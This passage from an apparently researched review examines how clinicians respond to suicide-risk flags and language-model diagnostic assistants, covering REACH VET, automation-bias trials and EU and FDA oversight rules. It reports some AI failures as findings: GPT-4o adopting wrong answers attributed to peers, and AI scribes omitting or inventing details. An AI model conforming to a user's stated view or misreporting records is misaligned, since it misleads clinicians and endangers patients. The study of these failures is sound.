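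The Vanderbilt researchers let clinicians type comments into the tool and received 40. In 32 of them, clinicians reported whether they had screened the patient or that the result was negative. In four, they said the alert was inappropriate for the patient, and in two, that the screening would have to wait. The comments show some disagreement with the model and some postponement, but they came from only 7% of visits, and people who dismiss an alert in a hurry are unlikely to write one.

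Researchers could separate the three explanations with data that hospitals mostly have already. Dismissals should rise when a clinic runs late if haste is the cause, and after a clinician has had several false alarms in a row if the cause is distrust. If clinicians are using good judgement, the patients whose alerts they dismiss should be in less danger than those they assess. An independent clinician could check this by assessing a random sample of the dismissed patients within a day or two, which would also give the first real estimate of under-reliance on such a flag. A compulsory menu of reasons would be cheaper, but a clinician in a hurry would probably pick the first item.

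### REACH VET's monthly list

In 2017 the VA's health service introduced REACH VET, a programme that lists high-risk patients instead of interrupting appointments. Each month a model ranks patients by their risk of suicide and selects the top 0.1% at each hospital and its clinics. The original model used 381 variables from the health record. The developers cut these to 61, such as earlier suicide attempts and mental health diagnoses, and the VA used this shorter version until 2025. At seven hospitals that government auditors visited, the list for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names.

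GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, describes the required next steps. A coordinator opens the list, then finds and notifies a suitable clinician for each veteran, normally within a week. Over the following week, the clinician reviews the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments that nobody followed up. The clinician then contacts the veteran, explains that they are at increased statistical risk, discusses what else might help and records the conversation.

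Compliance grew quickly. Clinicians evaluated the care of 46% of listed veterans in March 2017 and 88% in December 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). By September 2021 the figure was 99%, and 89% of attempts to contact veterans succeeded, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by McCarthy, the lead evaluator.

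These figures are far above the 42% response to Vanderbilt's pop-up. The VA makes a named person responsible for each step and tracks on a dashboard whether it has happened, so a clinician who thinks the model is nonsense still has to complete the review. The figures show that an organisation can get almost every flag answered if it assigns staff to the job. They do not show whether clinicians trust a list more than an alert, how often they agreed with the flag, or how often the review changed the patient's care.

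### Effects on care, attempts and deaths

The programme's effect is hard to measure because patients tend to enter the top 0.1% at their worst moment, often after an attempt or a stay in hospital, and many would improve anyway. To account for this, McCarthy and colleagues compared the six months before and after a patient entered the top 0.1%, did the same for patients just below the cut-off, and repeated both steps with equivalent patients from 2014 and 2015, before the programme began.

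The results for suicide attempts show how the method works. During the programme, the share of patients with a recorded attempt fell by ten percentage points in the top tier and by four in the tier below, a difference of six. Before the programme, the falls were seven and three points, a difference of four. The unadjusted estimate is therefore that the programme reduced the share by two percentage points, not the ten that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

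Adjusting for age and sex more than doubled the estimate, to five percentage points (95% confidence interval three to six). Later summaries call this a 5% reduction, which could mislead readers into thinking that attempts fell by a twentieth. Such a large change from adjusting for two basic characteristics is surprising, and it makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction. The direction is also open to some doubt, because the groups' trends still differed slightly before patients entered the programme. However, closer attention may have revealed more attempts, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

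Patients in the programme also completed an average of 0.31 more outpatient appointments over six months and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan (a written plan for coping with a suicidal crisis), the share who received one rose by about eight percentage points after adjustment.

The evaluation found no effect on deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) re-examined deaths with more patients and a longer follow-up. The estimated risk of suicide was 18% higher with the programme at six months, 25% higher at 12 months and 8% lower at 24 months, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The interval at 24 months runs from 32% lower to 24% higher, so the programme could still have a useful benefit or do some harm. The researchers calculate that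 detecting a 10% difference in suicide over a year would require about 1.4 million patients.

The model's accuracy is another reason not to expect a large effect on deaths. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the 61-variable model to five months of data from 2018. In an average month, it flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients. Of those flagged, 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days, a positive predictive value of 0.054%, or about one in 1,850. The other 176 suicides, 98% of the total, were among patients it did not flag.

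The first of those figures sounds worse than it is, because with about 179 suicides a month, even a perfect model that flagged 6,276 people could not have a positive predictive value above 2.9%. The model did much better at identifying people who would attempt suicide or die by it. About 325 of the flagged patients, or 5.2%, did so each month. That rate is high enough to justify phoning flagged patients and reviewing their care. But preventing every suicide among them in the month after they were flagged would have reduced the VA's total by only about 2%.

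### Patients the clinicians already knew

A flag can improve a decision only if clinicians learn something new from it or if it prompts them to act on what they already know. GAO found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans on REACH VET lists between February 2017 and June 2021 had no earlier high-risk flag from a clinician. This suggests that the model mostly found new people, but staff at all seven hospitals in the audit said they already knew most of the veterans on their lists because those veterans were in care.

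A psychiatrist may know a patient well, see them every fortnight and worry about them without ever having put a formal suicide-risk flag on their record. For such a patient, the monthly list gives the psychiatrist little except another task. The VA's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model may mainly identify people who already receive the VA's most intensive mental health care.

About 72% of all identifications were repeats, and more than 1,400 veterans appeared on the list more than 20 times. The VA lets clinicians decide whether to contact a veteran again after each repeat. This is a sensible way to limit alert fatigue, but a clinician may skip a familiar name in the month when the veteran's situation has changed.

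The list seems most useful for patients who are in touch with the hospital but not with its mental health staff. An official at one hospital gave the example of people newly diagnosed with cancer, whom the model flags because they use a lot of hospital care. VA officials have proposed combining the model with signs that a patient is drifting away from treatment. That would probably improve clinicians' decisions more than a small gain in accuracy would, since it would direct them to patients they are about to lose contact with.

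### Version 2.0

The VA has used a new model, REACH VET 2.0, since June 2025. Its developers used 650 predictors and data from 2016 to 2019 on more than seven million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, which reports that the new model identifies cases better than the old one. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk (2025)* reports that the model now includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The additions followed criticism that the old model overlooked women.

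Clinicians still decide what to do. Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* quotes a VA official who told Congress that a staff member either contacts the veteran or first reviews the information and decides whether contact is necessary. The evaluations of care, attempts and deaths all concern the 61-variable model. A better model should produce more useful lists, but clinicians who used the old lists for eight years may not notice the difference, and these events are so rare that clinicians could hardly detect it from their own patients.

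### Unexpected flags and missing flags

Clinicians compare a model with what they know of their patients. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators at three American health systems for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022). Kaiser Permanente Washington had put a flag in clinicians' schedules for patients in the top 5% of predicted risk. HealthPartners, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, gave case managers a weekly list of patients to phone. Kaiser Permanente Northwest was still considering the idea.

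At both systems using the model, it flagged some patients for no reason their clinicians could see. In Washington, clinicians were also surprised that it did not flag some patients despite what one called "a ton of previous hospitalizations or attempts", which left that clinician with "mixed feelings" and a lot of questions. The tools did not show the facts behind each score, so clinicians could not tell whether it reflected something they had missed or was a mistake. One case manager suspected that the model reacted to medication changes and new care providers, which for some patients were signs of improvement.

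The interviews show confusion and a wish for training on how the model works, but they don't show that these surprises destroyed clinicians' confidence. The researchers did not measure trust before and after, and 60% of the people they interviewed had a favourable first impression of the model. About a quarter had mixed feelings, and four thought it added little or nothing.

As with advice about antidepressants, only surprising flags can add to a clinician's judgement. One case manager, who had avoided asking some patients directly about suicide until the tool prompted the question, said "sometimes their answers surprised me". But most unexpected flags will be false alarms, and a clinician cannot tell from the flag alone which ones are worth following up. A clinician who ignores them all will usually be right about the patient, but will miss the few patients who are in danger.

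The missing flags are easier to explain. The model ranks patients against each other and flags only those above a cut-off, so a clinic for people with serious mental illness may have more patients with past attempts than the model can flag. Training could explain this in a few minutes. It would not, and should not, remove the suspicion that the model has missed something, because models miss most of the people who die by suicide.

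The interviews also show that logs are easy to misread. In Washington, clinicians had to switch the flag on themselves, and some never had. A researcher counting unanswered flags might have blamed distrust, when these clinicians had not seen any flags. At HealthPartners, case managers resented phoning the same people every week, and managers eventually let them use their discretion. Fewer calls after that change would have reflected better judgement about whom to phone. Some clinicians worried that they might be sued if they failed to act on a flag, which could make them respond to flags they did not believe.

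### A trial in behavioural health clinics

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, a much larger trial of the model behind these pilots. The trial was to include more than 50 behavioural health clinics at HealthPartners, Kaiser Permanente Northwest and Henry Ford Health in Michigan, with about 395,000 patients. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the tool, but in random order, so those still waiting serve as a comparison.

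These clinics already ask patients how often they have thought about being better off dead or hurting themselves. The flag is meant to catch at-risk patients whom that question misses. If a patient skips it or denies such thoughts but has a high score, the clinician is expected to go on to the Columbia scale as if the answer had been yes. There is a good case for this, since McCarthy notes that 72% of suicides in the VA occurred among patients who had denied such thoughts on the same question. It is also demanding for clinicians, who have to put a computer's estimate above what the patient has just told them.

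The main outcome is the rate of suicide attempts, fatal or not, in the 90 and 180 days after a visit. The researchers will also count the patients who would have been missed without the flag, and survey clinicians before the tool is introduced and six months after. Unlike the Vanderbilt trial, this one can therefore connect the flag, the clinician's response and the patient's outcome.

In the trial's plan, the researchers expect a suicide attempt within 90 days of 0.6% of visits, but they also say the trial can detect an absolute difference of 1.5% in attempt rates. A rate of 0.6% cannot fall by 1.5 percentage points. The 1.5% figure may refer to flagged patients, whose rate is higher, or to a relative difference. Readers will need to know which if the trial finds no effect, because a trial that can detect only a very large benefit could easily miss a modest one.

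### Patients without a flag

A clinician who sees no flag may conclude that the patient is safe and not ask about suicide. This would be an omission error, and it could be serious because many suicides occur among people the model does not flag.

The absence of a flag carries almost no information. By Harris and colleagues' figures, the average VA patient's risk of suicide in a given month was 2.85 in 100,000, and an unflagged patient's was 2.80. Learning that a patient is not on the list should therefore lower a clinician's estimate of their risk by about 2%, which is negligible in practice. A flag raises the estimate to 54 in 100,000, 19 times the average.

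Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, studied 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. Only 9.4% of them were in the top 1% for predicted risk in the month before they died, even though that cut-off is ten times as generous as the programme's. Nearly half were in a group the researchers classed as low risk. The patients in this group were older, more often married and more often physically ill, and had used mental health services less. Across the whole study, the top 1% included only about 2% of patients aged 75 or over, and 6% of Black patients compared with 10% of white patients.

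Clinicians had mostly missed the same people. Of the 4,358 patients outside the top 1%, only 42 had a high-risk flag from a clinician in the three months before they died. A simpler explanation than a fault in the model is that both clinicians and the model depend on what patients disclose and what staff write down, and the low-risk group's records had more gaps. Neither is likely to flag an 80-year-old widower who sees his doctor about his heart and never mentions his mood. Around 60% of veterans who die by suicide have had no VA care in the previous two years, according to Nextgov, so the model never scores them.

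None of this shows that the lack of a flag made any clinician less careful. Harris and colleagues and Levis and colleagues counted the cases that the model missed. Neither study looked at whether clinicians ask fewer questions because there is no flag, and nor did the Vanderbilt trial or the evaluations of REACH VET. The VA's policy of screening every patient for suicide risk at least once a year, with or without a flag, provides some protection. The interviews also offer a little reassurance, since the clinicians who complained about missing flags had obviously not taken a missing flag as a sign of safety. But they were talking about patients they knew, and a locum meeting the same patient for the first time might react differently.

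The effect would not be hard to measure. At Vanderbilt, 7,136 visits during the trial fell below the threshold, and the researchers had already built a search for notes that mention a suicide assessment. They could run it on those visits and on similar ones from the year before. If clinicians asked unflagged patients about suicide less often once the tool was in use, that would be evidence of false reassurance. The three-system trial could provide a stronger test because clinics start using the flag at randomly assigned times. Its researchers would also need to calculate scores for the earlier period, then compare how often clinicians assessed low-scoring patients before and after the flags appeared.

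## Language-model assistants and the errors clinicians let through

A suicide-risk flag gives the clinician a score without changing the patient's record, so a clinician who doubts the score can check the notes. An assistant built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis, give reasons for it, answer follow-up questions and summarise the record. If it has summarised the notes, the clinician may be checking its advice against evidence that the same software selected.

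A hypothetical patient, Daniel, has been depressed for two months. A note from four years ago describes a week when he hardly slept, spent his savings and felt wonderful. That week could point to bipolar disorder, in which an antidepressant on its own can set off mania. If the summary omits that week, a diagnosis of ordinary depression will fit everything on the screen, and the assistant's reasons will look sound. In the Canadian experiment with wrong summaries, psychiatrists could at least check the summaries against the full notes.

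*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) describes Psypilot, an assistant for psychologists that converts the current case into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then searches a database of clinical guidelines, and possibly session notes, for passages with similar numbers. The model drafts an answer from these passages and lists references for the psychologist to check. The psychologist can use the references to catch an invented claim, but not to find out whether the search missed a relevant passage.

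Summaries have the same weakness. Van Zyl cites reviews of AI scribes, which write up clinical sessions. The reviews found omissions, statements attributed to the wrong person and invented details, and none of the systems was consistently free of errors. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Clinicians can question a language model, unlike a risk score, but they may not do so often. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, only half of the 34 students with a language model asked it any follow-up questions, and the average was 0.7 questions per student.

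### Psychiatry residents with GPT-4's answers

The closest experiment with mental health clinicians seems to be a small one from Seoul. In *Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis*, Bang, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave 11 psychiatry residents 21 written cases to diagnose and 95 multiple-choice questions. They also tested five models on the same material in February 2024, and GPT-4 did best. The residents then saw GPT-4's answers and reconsidered every item on which they had differed from it. Many of GPT-4's answers were wrong, though the researchers had not planted any errors.

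With GPT-4's answers, the residents' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 62% to 82%, close to the model's own 85%. On the cases, their average F1 score, which penalises both missed and surplus diagnoses, rose from 47% to 60%, compared with 63% for GPT-4.

Bang and colleagues do not report how often residents followed GPT-4's wrong answers, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index *J*, the number of answers two sets share divided by the number of distinct answers across both. If each question takes one answer, the two sets agree on 2*J* ÷ (1 + *J*) of the questions. The index between residents and GPT-4 rose from 0.46 to 0.87, so their agreement rose from about 63% to 93%.

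| Of 95 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resident right | 59 | 78 |
| Resident agrees with GPT-4 | 60 | 88 |

GPT-4 was right on about 81 questions and wrong on 14. After reconsidering, the average resident still gave a different answer from GPT-4 on about seven questions. GPT-4 still scored three points more than the resident, so it must have been right on at least three of those seven and wrong on at most four. The resident therefore ended up with the same wrong answer on at least ten of the 14 questions GPT-4 got wrong.

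That is an over-reliance rate of at least 70% by the definition used for the invented clinicians at the start. But the residents would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. The same arithmetic shows that at most about seven of their first answers to the 14 questions were right. They therefore lost between zero and seven right answers because of GPT-4, and still gained 19 overall.

The residents rarely picked up one kind of error from GPT-4, which combined disorders that exclude each other, such as major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, in 30% of its diagnoses. The residents did this 0.9% of the time before seeing its answers and 1.7% after, a difference that could easily be chance. A resident who knows which disorders exclude each other can spot this mistake without working out what is wrong with the patient, which isn't possible when GPT-4 gives a single diagnosis that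 is plausible but wrong.

The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. *PsychBench* (2025) compared psychiatrists working with and without a language model. Junior and mid-level psychiatrists listed possible diagnoses more comprehensively with its help, but the gain in accuracy among juniors was not significant (p = .16). This comparison did not separate right advice from wrong advice either. No randomised trial seems to have given mental health clinicians language-model advice with planted errors yet, so the best evidence comes from general medicine.

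### Planted errors in general medical cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients with general medical problems, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

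| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's six cases came with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's share of correct first choices on the other three would have been about 29 points lower, twice the unadjusted difference. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

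The trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without an assistant. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a Saudi university, mistakenly describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians. The comparison group also had ChatGPT, so the drop combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment could separate these effects because its prescribers also made some choices without advice.

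After 20 hours of training, including practice in doubting the software, physicians in the trial were still susceptible to mistakes that the software presented confidently. All of them had taken the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a remedy. The trial, led from Lahore, also used general medical cases. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

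One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test) and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a coloured traffic light. The researchers based the rating on the average from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

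The traffic light gives physicians some indication of which recommendations to reject, which a general accuracy figure does not. But physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The published result also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

The light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. When researchers alter a recommendation, they usually make it contradict what a good model would output, so three other models have a fair chance of flagging it. But when a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on much the same text may make it too. The light would then turn green for a wrong answer, and the physician would have even less reason to look again.

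### How language models go wrong in psychiatry

One mistake the models make is overdiagnosis. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Karthik Sarma and colleagues at the University of California San Francisco. They used 93 cases from a psychiatric casebook, some to refine their prompts and the rest to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When they simply asked for the most likely diagnoses, GPT-4o found the right one in about 77% of cases, but only about 40% of the diagnoses it suggested were right.

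The researchers then turned the decision trees in a diagnostic handbook into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough. The model answered each question from the case, and its answers led along the tree to a diagnosis. If each case has one right diagnosis, the published rates imply roughly these results for 100 cases:

| Method | Right diagnoses found | Wrong diagnoses suggested |
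|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77 | 115 |
| Decision tree | 71 | 38 |

The tree eliminated 77 wrong diagnoses but also six correct ones. It could also help a clinician check the result, since a yes-or-no answer about how long a symptom lasted is easier to compare with the record than a page of reasoning. But the tree depends on the model interpreting each question correctly. Early versions confused substance use with medication side effects, and the researchers had to reword the questions. Sarma also expects much worse performance with real patients, whose problems are less tidy than those in a casebook.

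Language models can also be less biased than the professionals they advise. Wislocki, Sami and colleagues studied trauma-related diagnostic overshadowing in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (2025). In this bias, a clinician gives too much weight to a past trauma and too little to the patient's main symptoms. In an earlier study, 232 mental health professionals had read two short cases, one of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one of substance use disorder. One of the two patients had also been through a car accident or a sexual assault after the symptoms began, but neither case justified a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

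The researchers gave the same cases to ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and a version of Claude Sonnet in January 2025. When the patient with OCD had been sexually assaulted, 27 of 59 professionals (46%) chose OCD as the main diagnosis, compared with 145 of 160 model answers (91%). Llama gave all 15 of the models' wrong answers. For the patient with a substance use disorder who had also been sexually assaulted, 38% of professionals and 99% of model answers chose the right treatment.

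The 160 answers came from four models answering 40 times each, so they are not equivalent to answers from 160 independent clinicians. The models' advantage also depended on the question. When rating the likelihood of PTSD in the patient with OCD who had been assaulted, the models averaged 5.65 out of 7 and the professionals 5.78. The models' ratings were about 1 when the story included no trauma. An assistant may therefore give a therapist a good answer when asked for the main diagnosis, but encourage the usual mistake when asked whether the patient could have PTSD.

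The user's existing beliefs can also affect the answer. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* tested GPT-4o with and without five wrong answers attributed to peers. The model was always right without them, but with them it was right half the time when comparing circles, 40% of the time when identifying brain tumours and less often still when assessing children's drawings. There were only ten runs per condition, so the exact rates are unreliable. Still, if a psychiatrist types "I think this is bipolar disorder" and the assistant agrees, its agreement is weak evidence for the diagnosis.

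These models are old by the standards of the field, and today's models probably make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-4o, the newest of Sarma's three, came out in May 2024, and Wislocki and colleagues tested their models almost two years ago. More recently, *When conviction outpaces evidence* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 24 scenarios about adult ADHD to test whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, could distinguish stronger evidence from a user's growing confidence in a self-diagnosis. Its subtitle refers to "diagnostic boundary failures", so the concern still applies to newer models.

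### Why better advice is harder to correct

As an assistant improves, clinicians lose more by ignoring it and find its errors harder to catch. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, gives realistic numbers for medical diagnosis. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI system alone scored 90%. The hypothetical clinician in the table is right in 75% of cases, takes five minutes to check an answer, and makes mistakes independently of the assistant's.

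| Assistant's accuracy | Effect of always following it, per 100 cases | Checking time per wrong answer met | How often the assistant is right when only one of the two is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 fewer right | 12.5 minutes | 33% |
| 90% | 15 more right | 50 minutes | 75% |
| 98% | 23 more right | 4 hours 10 minutes | 94% |

Distrust is a good policy with the weakest assistant. But a clinician who ignores all of the best assistant's advice gives up 23 right answers in every 100 cases to avoid two wrong ones, and would have got some of those cases wrong anyway.

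The last column shows why the remaining errors get through. When a clinician and the 98% assistant disagree and one of them is right, it is nearly always the assistant. Deferring is then sensible, but a clinician who always defers will also defer in the rare case where their own answer would have protected the patient. Experience makes this worse, because someone who spends four hours checking to find one mistake will be tempted to stop checking. The later GPT models in Sarma's study did better than GPT-3.5, but such improvements tend to remove the easy-to-spot mistakes first, so a reader is less likely to notice those that remain.

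The assumption that clinicians and models make mistakes independently is too optimistic for psychiatry. If both have learned to over-attribute symptoms to trauma, they will often make the same mistake, and there will be no disagreement to prompt the clinician to reconsider.

Clinicians do not always benefit from a good model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from 2026 which find that clinicians with language models do better on average on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varies and publication bias may inflate it.

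### Deciding before seeing the advice

One countermeasure is to have clinicians record their own judgement before the assistant shows its answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, summarises earlier research as showing that such steps reduce over-reliance. Xu and colleagues' finding about the timing of wrong advice is consistent with this.

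The direct evidence with language models is less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own with clinicians who gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, but the difference was not significant. Both groups scored higher than clinicians with conventional resources, who averaged 75%.

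The order may still matter. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, deciding first could prevent an error in only about one case in ten, while a clinician who stuck to a first answer could reject good advice in the other nine. Only separate results for right and wrong AI opinions could show whether deciding first protects clinicians from errors.

Writing down a first opinion takes time, though nobody seems to have measured how much in mental health care. The rheumatology students, who rated their confidence before and after using the model, took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without it. Those three and a half extra minutes include reading and questioning the model, so recording an opinion should take less. A psychiatrist already has an opinion after an hour's assessment and might record it in 20 seconds. The extra time would be harder to spare in a 20-minute appointment,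 or for someone reviewing dozens of online patients.

Having clinicians decide first takes time, but it has other benefits. A hospital that stores their first answers can count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one, which Goddard considers the best measure of automation bias. Deciding first also keeps clinicians in practice. Van Zyl cites a study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. Their rate of finding precancerous growths without it fell from 28% to 22%. Psychiatrists could lose skill in the same way.

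Deciding first helps little if the clinician's only source is the assistant's summary. Daniel's psychiatrist would write "depression" before seeing the advice, and the advice would match. The psychiatrist has to read the important parts of the record first, which uses some of the time the summary was supposed to save. The clinician should also keep the first judgement out of the chat, because GPT-4o readily adopted wrong answers attributed to peers. Entering the judgement in a separate box that the model cannot read would solve that problem.

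Developers can also present output as a draft and require psychologists to confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences, as Roca and colleagues recommend. However, confirming may take only a click, without the reading that editing requires. At Vanderbilt, a click often led to no recorded assessment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took more work. A system that requires a written reason for rejecting advice, but none for accepting it, may therefore let through more of the errors that human review is supposed to stop.

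### SimClinician's simulated psychologists

Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built *SimClinician* to test the design of diagnostic tools before any clinician uses them. Its dashboard presents a recorded interview as a transcript, an analysis of the patient's voice, and an avatar that copies the patient's expressions without revealing their face. A model predicts how severe the patient's depression and PTSD are. The psychologist can accept the prediction, raise it, lower it or put off the decision. Rejecting the prediction takes more effort than accepting it.

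Cenacchi and colleagues simulated 480,000 decisions under 48 combinations of display and policy. They used 276 interviews and a program that chose actions according to set probabilities. No psychologists took part. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's predictions by 22.9 percentage points. The researchers call this step a "calibrated guardrail" that improves safety.

But the confirmation applies only to overriding the AI, and the program's rules determine its effect. When the program picks an override whose probability is below a threshold, it accepts the prediction instead. If a simulated psychologist has a 50% chance of accepting the prediction, a 30% chance of lowering it and a 20% chance of raising it, a threshold of 25% turns every decision to raise it into an acceptance, and acceptance rises from 50% to 70%. The size of the increase depends on the chosen threshold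 and probabilities, so it isn't evidence of how a psychologist would respond to an extra click.

The results also do not show whether the final decisions were more accurate, and there is reason to doubt that they were, particularly for PTSD. Even after the researchers adjusted them, the model's probabilities differed from the observed rates by an average of 17 percentage points for PTSD, compared with 3 for depression. The confirmation step also cut decisions to raise the predicted severity by two to three points under two of the three policies. Cenacchi and colleagues treat this as avoiding unnecessary escalation, but in some of those cases the psychologist could have noticed danger that the model had missed.

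The reported speed is also artificial. In 95% of cases the decision took less than about 139 milliseconds, too little time for a person to read a sentence. The figure measures how quickly the software responds, not whether clinicians would have time for the extra step during a working day.

Simulations like this can still reveal broken buttons and missing log entries, and show what would follow if clinicians behaved in a particular way. Cenacchi and colleagues accept that their simulated psychologists are simple and warn against mistaking simulated gains for clinical benefit. They propose a pilot with real clinicians, whose recorded choices would replace the invented probabilities. If that pilot included predictions known to be wrong, it could also show whether the extra click makes psychologists more careful or just more compliant.

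## Laws that require a human to review the advice

A confirmation step like SimClinician's is a design choice, but some laws now call for a "human in the loop", a person who reviews a system's output before it affects the patient. The European Union requires manufacturers to make such a review possible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some software from its device rules if clinicians can check the reasons for the software's advice. Illinois requires therapists to review and approve AI recommendations.

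### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
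- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The manufacturer can build these safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Either way, the article concerns what overseers are able to do, so a manufacturer can comply fully even if the psychiatrists who use its product never override it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since physicians trained to evaluate language models critically still made more mistakes when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

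The Act requires a second reviewer for matches made by software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but not for psychiatric recommendations. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

### Which psychiatric tools, and from when

Most psychiatric decision support would count as high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, conclude that EU device law clearly applies to software intended to predict relapse, support diagnosis, recommend treatment or monitor patients clinically. Tools like Aifred or a suicide-risk model would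 therefore probably qualify. Software that only drafts notes is harder to classify, although a summary that leaves out an episode of mania can change a diagnosis.

The oversight rule applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

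The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emotion recognition. Some sensor-based tools may belong on this list. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines put systems that infer a patient's health from physiological signals, such as gait or heart rhythm, in one of the listed categories.

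Some tools may never have to meet the high-risk duties. If a manufacturer puts a system on the EU market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so whether this deadline covers a public hospital's system depends on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

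The Commission could also narrow these duties before they begin. By August 2027, it must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the oversight rule in those cases. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry body had lobbied for the high-risk requirements to apply through device law instead. The amendment made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices.

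Hospitals must already support their staff's knowledge of AI, but an amendment removed the requirement to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient.

### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, a law of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

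1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It uses medical information, such as the patient's record, clinical guidelines or published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
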